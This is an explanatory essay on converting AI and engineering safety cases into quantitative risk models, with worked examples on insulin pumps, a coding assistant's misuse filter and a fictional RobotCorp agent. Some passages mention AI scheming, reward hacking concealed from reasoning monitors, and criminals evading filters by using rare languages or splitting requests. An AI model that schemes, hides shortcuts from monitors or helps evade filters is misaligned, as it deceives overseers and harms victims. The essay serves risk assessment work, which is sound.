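# Using safety case arguments in quantitative risk estimates

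## What a safety case contains and what a risk model calculates

A safety case uses evidence and organised reasoning to argue that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes its definition from British defence practice, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". It dates the formal start of the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links the method's growth to disasters, notably the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The rail, aviation, medical, defence and car industries now use safety cases. Since 2024, researchers have been adapting them to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind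 have included them in their safety frameworks.

A risk model is a set of scenarios in which something goes wrong, with estimates of how often each one starts, how likely it is to lead to harm, and how bad the harm would be. Its output is a number with a unit, such as deaths per year or dollars of damage per year.

### The parts of a safety case

Hawkins uses the example of a pump that gives a patient controlled doses of insulin. The top-level claim, which the whole case supports, is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". Nearly every word of this claim needs a definition, which the case supplies as context. One reference specifies the pump design, another points to the user's guide for the meaning of "routine use", and a third defines "adequately safe" as every hazard being as low as reasonably practicable. Under this British test, no further reduction is required once its cost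 would be out of proportion to the benefit. A hospital cannot rely on the case if it buys a different pump or uses this one in a way that goes against the guide.

Sub-claims support the top-level claim. The pump's hazard log lists three hazards (low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection), so the case has three sub-claims, each stating that the pump's makers have dealt with one of them. The author keeps dividing claims until reaching leaf claims, which rest directly on evidence and have no further claims beneath them. For the low-blood-sugar hazard, a leaf claim might be that an alarm sounds whenever the pump delivers more than the set dose, and the evidence might be a report of bench tests.

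This argument has a gap, because showing that the pump is safe from three hazards doesn't rule out a fourth. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls a statement that closes such a gap a side-claim, and requires evidence for it as for any other claim. If the side-claim is true, the sub-claims entail their parent claim rather than merely suggesting it. Not every safety case meets that standard. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2021) has an example in which "All credible hazards have been identified" appears as an assumption, which it defines as a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. The same sentence can therefore have a thorough hazard analysis behind it in one safety case and nothing in another. Any hazard missing from the hazard log will also be missing from a risk model built from the case.

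The last part is the defeater, a reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or an argument step might fail. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a hospital record of a pump overdosing a patient without sounding its alarm. An undercutting defeater removes support for the claim without showing that it is false. For example, if the engineers ran their bench tests on an earlier version of the software, the alarm may still work, but the tests no longer show that it does. *Assurance 2.0* requires authors to search for defeaters as methodically as engineers search for hazards. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the approach to an AI developer's claim that "Incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day". The evidence for this claim has a defeater,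 so the developer has to refute the defeater, fix the problem, or record what is left as a residual doubt.

Real safety cases tend to be long, and Hawkins's distinction between risk arguments and confidence arguments makes them easier to read. Everything in a risk argument has a direct place in the causal chain leading to a hazard, as the pump's alarm does. A confidence argument gives reasons for believing the risk argument, for instance that the testers were competent and their instruments sound. Many authors mix the two, often producing a rambling document in which the reader struggles to find what protects the patient from the hazard.

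### Two notations

Authors usually draw the argument as a diagram. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. GSN puts claims ("goals") in rectangles, reasoning steps ("strategies") in parallelograms, and references to evidence ("solutions") in circles. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own shapes. The main alternative is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the British firm Adelard, which is named after its three main elements. The word "argument" is confusing at first, because in CAE it means a single step, while most people use it for the whole tree.

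Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* makes the argument element optional, so an author may link a claim directly to its evidence where the reasoning is straightforward. This is sensible for a claim like "Unit testing is complete", but harder to defend for higher-level claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise a template for frontier AI in which evidence, with no argument, supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. A reader of such a case has to guess the causal link between test results and real-world attacks, which building a risk model requires.

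Writing an argument in either notation does not make it true, as SCSC states explicitly for GSN. The British Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, quoted by Hawkins, found that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

### Arguments that an AI system is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four types of argument that an AI system is safe. An inability argument is that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting. A control argument is that restrictions such as monitoring prevent the harm, even if the system might be dangerous without them. A trustworthiness argument is that the system will reliably behave as its developers intend, even though it could cause the harm. A deference argument relies on the judgement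 of AI advisers that have proved trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as systems grow more capable, since inability is the first argument to stop being true.

The evidence for these arguments differs from the evidence for a conventional system such as a pump. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers design a conventional system to a specification, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do after they have trained it. A claim such as "the model cannot perform X harmful capability" therefore depends on tests. Nobody can test it directly by letting people attempt a catastrophe, so a red team (specialists who play the attacker) devises proxy tasks, and the developer argues that a model that fails these would also fail at the real thing. Replacing a hard-to-test claim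 with a related, testable one is called substitution, and the argument depends heavily on it.

### What a risk model calculates

Engineers usually start with the "risk triplet" that Kaplan and Garrick published in 1981: a scenario, its probability and its consequence. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) gives the simplest calculation, in which the risk of one scenario is its probability times its consequence, and the risk of the whole system is the sum over all the scenarios. The sum is too high if two scenarios describe the same accident and too low if a scenario is missing.

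Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a version with three terms:

risk = frequency of initiating events × probability that the sequence completes × harm

The first term is a rate, such as attempted attacks per year. The second is a probability, and the third is the amount of harm per completed sequence, so the product is harm per year. For deliberate misuse, they split the first term further into the number of people who might try and the number of attempts each makes in a year. AI could change these separately, by tempting more people to try or by letting each of them work faster.

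The middle term is needed because most initiating events do not lead to an accident. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, describes a fault in the power supply to a magnet. If the protection system detects the fault early, the beam leaves the machine and nothing else happens. If it detects the fault late, the beam drifts off its orbit and particles strike the equipment. The initiating event is the same in both cases, so we can infer little about the risk from its frequency alone.

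An assessor can break the middle term down further, step by step. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give a simplified form for AI:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused)

The vertical bar means "given". If there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, a 10% chance that somebody misuses the capability if it exists, and a 2% chance that the misuse leads to harm, the scenario has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000. Each probability after the first is conditional on the previous step having happened. The 2% is therefore the share of misuse that ends in harm, and an assessor who confuses it with the overall chance of harm will be off by a factor of 20.

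This formula gives a probability over whatever period the assessor has chosen. It doesn't measure severity, which is why Wisakanto and colleagues pair each likelihood with one of six severity levels. The 50% for the first factor is the assessor's confidence that the model has the capability, which it either has or lacks, while the other two factors are chances that something will happen.

### Four tools for the calculation

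A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. It joins causes with AND if all of them must occur and with OR if any one is enough. For example, a severe insulin overdose might require that the pump delivers too much AND the alarm stays silent AND nobody notices. The alarm could stay silent because of a broken speaker OR a software fault.

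An event tree runs the other way, forwards from an initiating event, and branches wherever events could go differently. Each branch has a probability conditional on the branches before it, and multiplying the initiating event's frequency by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that outcome. In an example with made-up numbers, 10,000 insulin pumps deliver too much insulin a total of 40 times a year. The alarm sounds 95% of the time, and when it fails, the patient or a carer notices the problem 75% of the time.

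| Path | Calculation | Times per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 40 × 0.95 | 38 | No harm |
| Alarm fails, somebody notices | 40 × 0.05 × 0.75 | 1.5 | Mild low blood sugar |
| Alarm fails, nobody notices | 40 × 0.05 × 0.25 | 0.5 | Severe low blood sugar, hospital |

The three frequencies add up to 40, as they must. The probability of the path to a severe episode is 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.0125. If a severe episode leads to three days in hospital on average, the risk equation gives 40 × 0.0125 × 3, or 1.5 hospital days a year across all the pumps.

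A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which the probability of each variable is conditional on those that point to it. It is most useful when one cause affects several parts of a system. For example, a software fault that silences the pump's alarm might also freeze the display that the patient would have checked. A network can show the fault pointing to both, whereas the simple tree above uses a single 25% for every kind of alarm failure.

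Monte Carlo simulation accounts for uncertainty in the inputs. The assessor gives each input a range of values with probabilities, and a computer draws one value for each, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times. Murray and colleagues run it on experts' best guesses and their lowest and highest plausible values. This produces a spread of possible annual losses, from which they can state the probability that damage will exceed a given sum.

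### Why carry material from one to the other

Murray and colleagues say the two methods differ in their logic, because a safety case follows the order of an argument and their models follow the order of events. But both use much the same information. The pump's safety case already lists the hazards, identifies the alarm as a barrier, and includes the alarm's test results and the known reasons to doubt those results. Anyone building the event tree from scratch would have to collect all of this again, so Wisakanto and colleagues propose using a safety case's reasoning as input to the risk model.

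In older industries, engineers usually assess the risks first and build the safety case on that assessment. SCSC's example of a piece of evidence, for instance, is a fault tree. Frontier AI has less risk assessment to build on. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases tend to argue from tests on a finished model and pay too little attention to managing risk throughout development, and Murray and colleagues describe quantitative risk modelling for AI as still in its infancy. For some AI systems, the safety case may well therefore be the most orderly account available of how harm could occur.

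A safety case usually doesn't give a rate of failure or harm. Clymer and colleagues define safety as a probability of catastrophe below some threshold, for example 0.1% over the deployment period, but they treat putting probabilities on the individual claims as optional, and most safety cases conclude only that the system is "safe enough". That is of little use to a regulator with a numerical limit. The US aviation regulator, for instance, requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The insulin pump could pass its own test at half a severe episode a year, or at five if the next improvement were expensive enough, and the top-level claim would be the same.

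## Deciding which parts of a safety case can be used

A top-level claim of "safe enough" gives an assessor nothing to calculate with, so any useful input to a risk model must come from further down the argument. Wisakanto and colleagues describe the reasoning chains in safety cases as "readily transferable inputs" and name six kinds: structured arguments, causal relationships, failure modes, dependencies, claimed conditional probabilities and control measures. But Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, think some of the techniques in safety cases make them "particularly ill-suited as a risk mapping tool". How useful a safety case is depends largely on which of these items the assessor wants to use, and for what.

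### Safety cases as a source of inputs

A chatbot with a filter that blocks dangerous requests illustrates most of the six inputs. The filter is a control measure. One of its failure modes might be that it misses requests in languages that were rare in its training data. If a second filter runs on the same underlying model, the two have a dependency. A claim that the filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests is a conditional probability, the chance that a request is blocked given that it is dangerous. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to use such items to inform and justify their estimates, rather than copy them in directly.

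The worked example is suitably cautious. An assessor needs to estimate how likely an attacker is to get around the model's safety guidelines, which is one step in a misuse pathway. A red team has bypassed a particular safety filter in 30% of its attempts under certain conditions. The assessor considers those conditions, comparable scenarios, the rest of the system and how relevant the result is to this step, then records the 30% as partial evidence for the step's likelihood. The other steps in the pathway need their own estimates.

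The evidence is only partial because real attacks differ from the test. Attackers might face a second safeguard that the red team did not, which would lower the figure. They might also keep trying, which would raise it. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). Wisakanto and colleagues can tolerate some error because they sort likelihoods into broad bands, the highest of which covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10. Estimates of 15%, 30% and 45% would all fall in that band. Such errors matter more in a model that multiplies exact percentages.

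The 30% comes from a red team, though. Wisakanto and colleagues say the idea applies similarly to safety cases but give no example, and the two may not be similar. A red team tries to break the safeguard, while the author of a safety case usually hopes to show that it works. An assessor should therefore be more suspicious of a low failure rate from a safety case than of one from a red team.

Wisakanto and colleagues also let an argument lower a likelihood without supplying a number. One way is an inability argument: if the evidence shows that the system lacks a capability that the pathway requires, the assessor can give that pathway a lower likelihood, even an extremely low one. The other is to find a bottleneck, a step so difficult that it limits the whole pathway. Every step has to happen for the harm to occur, so the pathway can't be more likely than its least likely step:

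P(A and B and C) ≤ the smallest of P(A), P(B) and P(C)

Suppose that only 2% of attempted bank intrusions get past the second login check. The probability that an attempt ends in theft is then at most 2%, however much an AI system helps with the earlier steps. This limit applies only to attacks that have to pass the check. If the AI system helps attackers beat or bypass the check, the assessor has to estimate the limit again.

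Inability arguments are harder to use, partly for reasons that Wisakanto and colleagues themselves give: tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, failing to demonstrate a capability does not prove its absence, and testers probably fail to draw out a model's full abilities more often than not. These limits make it hard to justify assigning an extremely low probability because a model failed some tests. If an assessor is 95% confident that the capability is absent, there is still a 5% chance that it is present, and the inability argument alone can't lower the pathway's probability below 5%. To reach one in a million this way, the assessor would need to be 99.9999% confident, and I doubt that any set of capability tests could justify that.

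### Why a safety case makes a poor map of risk

Touzet and colleagues compare safety cases with scenario building, which means setting out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm. Someone building scenarios tries to think through the ways harm could happen, while someone writing a safety case looks for the minimum evidence needed to argue credibly that the system is safe. Touzet and colleagues argue that even a perfect safety case would not necessarily explore every path to a harm.

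A safety case that relies on an inability argument can leave out much of what a risk estimate needs. To argue that a chatbot can't help a novice carry out a complicated attack, a developer might only need to show that it fails at one essential step. An assessor then learns a lot about that step and perhaps nothing about the others. If the next version of the chatbot can do the step, the argument no longer holds, and the assessor doesn't know what else would stop the novice from causing harm.

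The second objection is that a safety case follows the order of an argument, not the order of events. A developer might support "the model is safe from misuse by hackers" with separate claims about phishing and ransomware, but neither claim causes the one it supports. Touzet and colleagues add that some evidence, such as formal verification (a mathematical proof that software meets its specification) or compliance with a standard, doesn't correspond to any particular sequence of events.

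This problem is worse when a safety case substitutes a test the developer can run for one it can't. For example, a developer who can't test whether a model could break into a company's network might test whether it can solve hacking exercises. Solving an exercise is not a step in any real attack, so a pathway copied from the argument would include an event that doesn't lead to the harm. The assessor has to replace that event with the real step, whose probability is less certain than it might seem from the test score.

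The last objection is that a persuasive safety argument can hide scenarios nobody has examined. Touzet and colleagues call this "argumentative closure" and credit the idea to Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). They report that Leveson also warned of confirmation bias, in which authors focus on evidence of safety and unconsciously disregard the rest. She thought safety cases would work better if their authors tried to show that the system was unsafe.

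### Does Leveson's criticism hold up?

Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, accepts Leveson's point about confirmation bias but disputes her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". He finds no source for it and says that the published North Sea data do not support it. Wilkinson is hardly neutral, having spent ten years at the British safety regulator, where he worked on developing the offshore safety case regime. But he cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules improved the identification and control of hazards. For some companies, writing a safety case was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. A safety case can therefore uncover scenarios as well as hide them. Wilkinson and Leveson agree that there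 have been few rigorous studies, so nobody can say how often each happens.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins likewise call the risk of confirmation bias credible, but they reject some other criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only produce safety cases at the end of development. That reply is weaker for frontier AI, where, as Feakins and colleagues complain, safety cases tend to justify a finished model. By then the developer has spent the money and wants to release it, so there is more pressure to find the model safe.

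One remedy, from Hawkins, is for authors to look for challenges to each new level of the argument before they continue. Wilkinson puts more weight on having a competent regulator challenge the finished document. An assessor should find out whether either happened, because a safety case that nobody has seriously challenged is much weaker evidence than one that has withstood a serious challenge.

### How far the two positions conflict

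Touzet and colleagues object to using a safety case as a substitute for risk modelling. Wisakanto and colleagues don't propose this, so the two groups disagree less than it first appears. Wisakanto and colleagues treat safety cases as one source among several, alongside benchmarks and red-team results, and look for hazards by working through a separate list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world.

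Wisakanto and colleagues are also fairly critical of safety cases. They warn that authors may choose a convenient setting, narrower than the one in which people will use the system, and so exclude some risks by definition. In a comparison of assessment methods, they rate safety cases "low" on robustness to mitigation failure and probabilistic risk assessment "high". Their project page, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, defines a robust method as one that estimates how likely safeguards are to fail and includes this in the result. These ratings are their own judgements and favour their own method, but they suggest that the group would not accept a safety case in place of a risk model.

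Touzet and colleagues concede that safety cases are "potentially complementary" to risk models and that looking for defeaters can improve an assessor's understanding of risk scenarios. Murray and colleagues go further and call the two approaches "highly complementary", but all eight of them also co-wrote the Touzet paper, so the two views aren't independent. Both groups mainly have the opposite transfer in mind, in which a risk estimate becomes evidence in a safety case. If an assessor transfers material both ways, an estimate could end up supporting itself.

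Some real disagreement remains, because the objections to replacement also affect inputs. They affect different inputs in different ways.

An incomplete safety case mostly affects the estimate of total risk. If it covers three of the five ways a model could cause some harm, the assessor's estimates for those three may be good, but their sum will be too low. The assessor has to use other sources to find the other two.

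The objections about order and substitution apply to causal relationships, so calling these "readily transferable" seems too strong. How much work the assessor faces depends on the safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which is about cyberattacks, has developers identify risk models, derive proxy tasks from them, and then connect the tasks to test results. A safety case that follows this template should contain a usable causal account near the top of the argument, but not further down, where the argument relies on proxy tasks. Feakins and colleagues criticised this template for supporting a major claim with evidence but no argument, so the assessor may still have to supply a missing link.

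Confirmation bias is the most serious problem with using numbers from a safety case. For example, a developer might commission five red-team exercises, which bypass a safeguard in 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of attempts, and cite only the first. The 10% is a real result, but it is half the average. Checking the cited report would not reveal the other four results, so the assessor has to ask for the results of every test the developer ran.

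For the same reason, failure modes are probably the safest part of a safety case to use. An author who wants to show that a system is safe has little motive to invent weaknesses, so the weaknesses a safety case reports are more believable than the strengths. The list of failure modes may still be incomplete.

### Six checks before using an item

Suppose an assessor wants to estimate the yearly cost of online extortion against small firms by unskilled criminals who use an AI coding assistant. The assistant's developer has published a safety case. Before using anything in it, the assessor can ask six questions.

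1. Does the claim concern the same version of the system? Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, point out that retraining, fine-tuning or giving a model new tools can invalidate old evidence. If the assistant runs on another company's model, that company may also update it without notice.
2. Does the setting match? The developer may have tested the assistant in its own app, while some customers connect it to software that can act on other computers.
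3. Are the actors the same? A result from expert testers with two days to spare is weak evidence about novices with six months.
4. I​s it the same harm? Feakins and colleagues quote a definition of catastrophe, from Clymer and colleagues, that involves billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Extorting $50,000 from a small firm is nowhere near this, so a claim that the assistant is unlikely to cause a catastrophe gives the assessor no help.
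5. Does the time period match? A 0.1% chance of harm over a six-month deployment is about 0.2% over a year, but only if the danger stays constant. I​t may not, since criminals learn.
6. Can the assessor see the evidence? A one-line summary of a test rarely contains enough detail to answer the other five questions. Wisakanto and colleagues note that restricted access can significantly limit an assessment, particularly for closed commercial systems.

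The checks mainly determine how much of an item can be used, so an item that fails one may still be useful. A test on last year's AI model may be a poor guide to how often the current one succeeds at some task, but criminals probably still need the task done, so it can stay in the risk model. An assessor who can't see the evidence for a safeguard's success rate can still include the safeguard in the risk model and get the rate from another source.

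### Five uses for what remains

The assessor can then classify each item as a parameter (a value used in the calculation), a bound on a parameter, a piece of causal structure, a prompt for a new scenario, or not useful. The table classifies some invented items from the coding assistant's safety case.

| I​tem in the safety case | Use | What the assessor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The current filter blocked 70% of extortion-related requests written by novices in a realistic test | Parameter | Enters 30% as the chance that a single request gets through |
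| The developer limits access to 4,000 verified customers | Bound | Allows at most 4,000 customers who might misuse their own accounts |
| An attacker must find a weakness, exploit it and avoid detection; the developer tested these steps on an older model | Causal structure | Keeps the three steps and estimates their probabilities afresh |
| The developer assumes that nobody will steal the model | Prompt for a new scenario | Adds a scenario in which criminals run a stolen copy without the filter |
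| The developer complies with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | No use | Leaves it out of the calculation |

A parameter has to pass all six checks and measure a quantity in the risk equation, such as the number of attempts in a year or the probability that a step succeeds. Many percentages in safety arguments don't measure such a quantity. For example, Feakins and colleagues mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the risk of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Before using the 1%, an assessor would need to know what it is 1% of, because a share of test runs, a share of real tasks and the chance that a model is a schemer at all would belong in different places in the equation.

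It is easy to mistake a lower bound for an upper bound. Capability tests normally give a lower bound. If a model completed 20% of a set of tasks, it may score higher with better tools or more time. A safety argument needs an upper bound, which usually comes from a hard limit on access or quantity, such as the cap on customers in the table. That cap doesn't cover criminals who use stolen accounts, so the assessor has to count them separately.

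The causal structure of a safety case is often worth keeping even when none of its numbers are usable. The assessor can use it to work out which probabilities to look for and in what order the events happen. Hawkins's distinction between risk arguments and confidence arguments helps the assessor find this structure. Where an author has mixed the two, the assessor can tell which kind of argument a claim belongs to by asking what would happen if it were false. For example, the claim that a filter works is part of the risk argument, because more criminals would get the help they asked for if it didn't. The claim that the testers were well qualified is part of the confidence argument. If it were false, no one would be harmed as a result, but the assessor should trust the test results less.

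Prompts come from a safety case's assumptions, its unresolved defeaters and its statement of what the author has left out. They partly answer Wisakanto and colleagues' complaint about narrow settings. If a developer writes that the safety case covers only English-language use, the assessor can add a scenario for use in other languages, even though the safety case doesn't cover that scenario's risk. But a prompt is only a reason to investigate. For example, an assumption that nobody will steal the model contains no information about how likely theft is.

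The "no use" category will probably be larger than developers would like. Compliance with a management standard may well make a company more careful, but the assessor can't use it to change the probability of any step in the extortion pathway by a defensible amount. Comparisons can be just as unhelpful. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often argue that an AI system is no worse than an existing human or automated one that was never formally certified. Unless the assessor has a separate estimate of the existing system's risk, they can't tell how much risk "no worse" allows.

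## Turning claims and argument steps into events and causal links

A safety case consists of statements that are true or false, while a risk model consists of events that happen or don't, in some order and with some frequency. An assessor therefore can't copy a claim such as "the filter is effective against misuse" into an event tree, however good the evidence for it. The assessor first has to translate the claim into an event, such as "the filter lets a dangerous request through."

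### Translating a single claim

Suppose the filter belongs to the coding assistant that unskilled criminals might use to extort money from small firms. The assessor can translate the claim in five steps.

1. Restate the claim as an observable condition. When a customer asks for help breaking into a company's network, the filter blocks the request before the assistant answers.
2. Negate it to get a candidate failure event. The assistant answers such a request.
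3. Ask what would cause the event and what would follow. The criminal might write in a language that the filter handles badly, or split the request into harmless-looking parts. Afterwards the criminal has instructions, which may or may not work.
4. Place the event on a risk pathway. A criminal chooses a firm, asks for help, gets past the filter, breaks into the network and locks the files, and the firm pays.
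5. Add pathways that the safety case omits. For example, the assistant might write a script for a phone call that tricks an employee into revealing a password, and a filter trained on hacking requests might not recognise it.

Here, a condition is observable if someone with complete records could tell whether it held in each case. "Effective" is not observable because two people could read the same logs and disagree about whether it applies.

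Claims that contain words like "all" or "at least" need care when negated. Negating "the filter blocks all dangerous requests" gives "the filter misses at least one", which is almost certain to happen over a year and so is of little use to the assessor. Negating "the filter blocks at least 95%" gives "the filter blocks fewer than 95%", which describes the filter's quality and isn't an event. In both cases the event to write down is a single miss, and the 95% is information about how often misses happen.

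For the third step, engineers often draw a bow-tie diagram, with the failure event as the knot, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Touzet and colleagues include this diagram among the classical tools they adapt to AI.

The fourth step also works as a test, because an event on a pathway needs something before it that makes it possible and something after it that brings the harm closer. If the assessor can find neither, the original claim was probably about the evidence. For example, "An outside laboratory repeated the tests" becomes "no outside laboratory repeated the tests", which does not cause anyone to be extorted.

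### Why support is not causation

The lines in a safety case diagram cannot automatically be reused as causal arrows, because a line shows that one statement is a reason to believe another, not that one event makes another more likely to happen. Sometimes both are true, as when a working alarm supports the claim that a patient is safe and also helps to keep the patient safe.

Argument steps and causal links often run in opposite directions. A developer might cite a model's low score on hacking exercises to show that it has little hacking skill. The score supports the claim about skill, but the lack of skill causes the low score. The assessor can check the causal direction by imagining that someone changes one item directly and considering whether the other would change. If the developer altered the recorded score, the model would be no better or worse at hacking, so no causal arrow runs from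 score to skill.

The steps of an argument can also come in a different order from the events. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) constructs a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. One branch deals with scheming, which here means the agent secretly sabotaging the robots' code. It has three "legs": the agent lacks the ability to do this, physical limits on the robot prevent harm even if the code is bad, and code review catches bad code before it enters the product.

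The events would happen in a different order from the legs of the argument. The agent writes the bad code, review misses it, and the robot ships before the physical limits matter. Swapping the second and third legs doesn't change the argument, but it matters in an event tree because each probability is conditional on the earlier events. The physical limits are only relevant to code that has already got past review, which may well be subtler than average sabotage.

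### Decomposition

A decomposition splits a claim into sub-claims, and the assessor has to work out how the failures of those sub-claims combine. A diagram rarely helps, because it usually shows every decomposition the same way, as a row of sub-claims under a parent claim.

If the sub-claims cover different hazards, their failures join with OR. An insulin pump is unsafe if its makers failed to deal with low blood sugar, high blood sugar, or infection. If the sub-claims describe successive safeguards, their failures join with AND. Barrett and colleagues note that a defect missed in review injures somebody only if RobotCorp's physical controls also fail. Using OR here would count every missed defect as an injury.

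A decomposition can also list the things that a harm requires. RobotCorp's inability leg comes from a safety case by Google DeepMind, which argues that an AI needs both stealth at the level of top humans and basic situational awareness to cause unacceptable harm by scheming. In a fault tree, an AND gate joins the two abilities, so showing that the model lacks either one rules out the pathway. But Barrett and colleagues record the objection that a misaligned AI could cause harm without situational awareness. If the objection is right, the assessor has to draw a separate route to the harm that bypasses the AND gate.

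Some decompositions divide a risk budget. RobotCorp's top-level claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. The safety case allows 1 in 20,000 for harms that involve human malice and the same for harms that don't, then splits the second allowance equally between scheming and honest mistakes. These are targets, so the assessor can't enter them as estimates. They also add up correctly only if every scenario belongs to exactly one branch. A scenario in which an angry engineer persuades the agent to write dangerous code could belong to two. Barrett and colleagues assign such cases to the branch of the dominant cause, but say they haven't yet tested this rule on hybrid pathways.

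### A seven-day limit made of three shorter ones

AND and OR don't properly describe a decomposition whose parts are lengths of time. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives an example, with hypothetical details, that expands part of the 2024 template for arguing that a frontier model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A developer can't test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet, so the developer in the example promises to watch for novel attacks after release and to switch the system off in time.

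The claim, labelled C2.2.1, is that detecting a novel type of attack and taking the AI offline will take at most seven days. It has three sub-claims:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.

A side-claim adds that these activities follow one another without delay.

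Restating the sub-claims as observable conditions exposes a problem with the last one. Read literally, the top-level claim becomes false when the system starts to pose an unacceptable risk, which could be before anybody has detected an attack. The three periods add up to seven days only if the last one starts when the updated safety case shows that the top-level claim is false, so the assessor should restate the sub-claim that way.

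The restated version also reveals a failure that can occur without a missed deadline. The developer might finish the update on time but wrongly conclude that the system is still safe, and nobody would then take it offline. This wrong conclusion needs its own event on the pathway.

Suppose, though, that the update reaches the right conclusion. The total time is then a sum:

total time = detection + update + shutdown + any delays in between

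If the developer meets all three deadlines and there are no delays, the total can't exceed 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 days. The sub-claims and the side-claim are therefore sufficient for the main claim, but not necessary, because time saved in one activity can make up for time lost in another. The table gives some possible cases, in days.

| Detection | Update | Shutdown | Delays | Total | Deadline missed | Seven-day limit |
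|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 7 | None | Met |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 | Detection | Met |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 7 | Update | Met |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 | Detection | Broken |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 | None | Broken |

An assessor who negated each sub-claim and joined the results with OR would count the second and third cases as failures, which can greatly overstate the failure rate. Suppose that detection takes one day in 80% of cases and three days in the other 20%. The update takes three days in 75% of cases and five days in the other 25%, however long detection took. Shutdown always takes one day, and there are no delays. The developer misses a deadline in 20% of cases, but the total exceeds seven days only when detection takes three days and the update takes five, which happens in 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%, of cases. The OR gate therefore gives four times the true failure rate.

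*Assessing confidence* states that its calculations assume the sub-claims are both sufficient and necessary. It also notes that a faster update could leave more time for the shutdown, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. For the same reason, the 20% confidence that one of its methods gives for C2.2.1 is better read as a minimum than as an estimate, even if the inputs are right. An assessor who wants a cautious upper limit on the chance of failure can still use the OR gate, as long as it includes the side-claim. Without the side-claim, the gate would miss the last case in the table.

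It is usually better to keep the total time as a quantity than to reduce it to "met" or "broken", because passing the seven-day limit doesn't suddenly change what an attacker can do. Totals of eight and eighty days would both count as "broken", but the first gives criminals one more day to use the system and the second gives them seventy-three.

Taking the system offline stops criminals from using it to prepare new attacks, but malicious software that they have already released can keep spreading. RobotCorp has a similar problem, since suspending the coding agent doesn't affect the code in robots that customers already own. Barrett and colleagues add an audit of the shipped code, with a recall if the code fails the audit, and count what remains as residual risk. In the cyber example, the assessor needs one event for attacks that begin before the shutdown and another for damage that continues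 after it.

### Substitution

The same cyber argument includes a substitution. The premise is that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion in losses in the seven days after its detection. The conclusion is that a novel attack using AI won't cause that much harm in seven days either.

The pathway should include the AI-enabled attack causing more than $1 billion in harm. Past attacks are evidence about how likely that event is, not separate events on the pathway. Writing the event down also shows that the two seven-day periods start at different times. The historical period starts when somebody detects the attack, whereas the period in C2.2.1 includes the time before detection. The historical comparison therefore leaves out losses before detection.

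In general, the assessor puts the real event on the pathway and attaches the substitute to it as a measurement. The causal arrow usually runs from the real event to the measurement. The side-claim that justified the substitution becomes an assumption about how strongly the two are correlated, and that correlation can change.

A training run at Google illustrates such a change. Developers can look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its grading to take a shortcut to a good score, by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. A safety case might therefore replace "the model rarely takes shortcuts" with "the model rarely mentions shortcuts in its reasoning". *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning.

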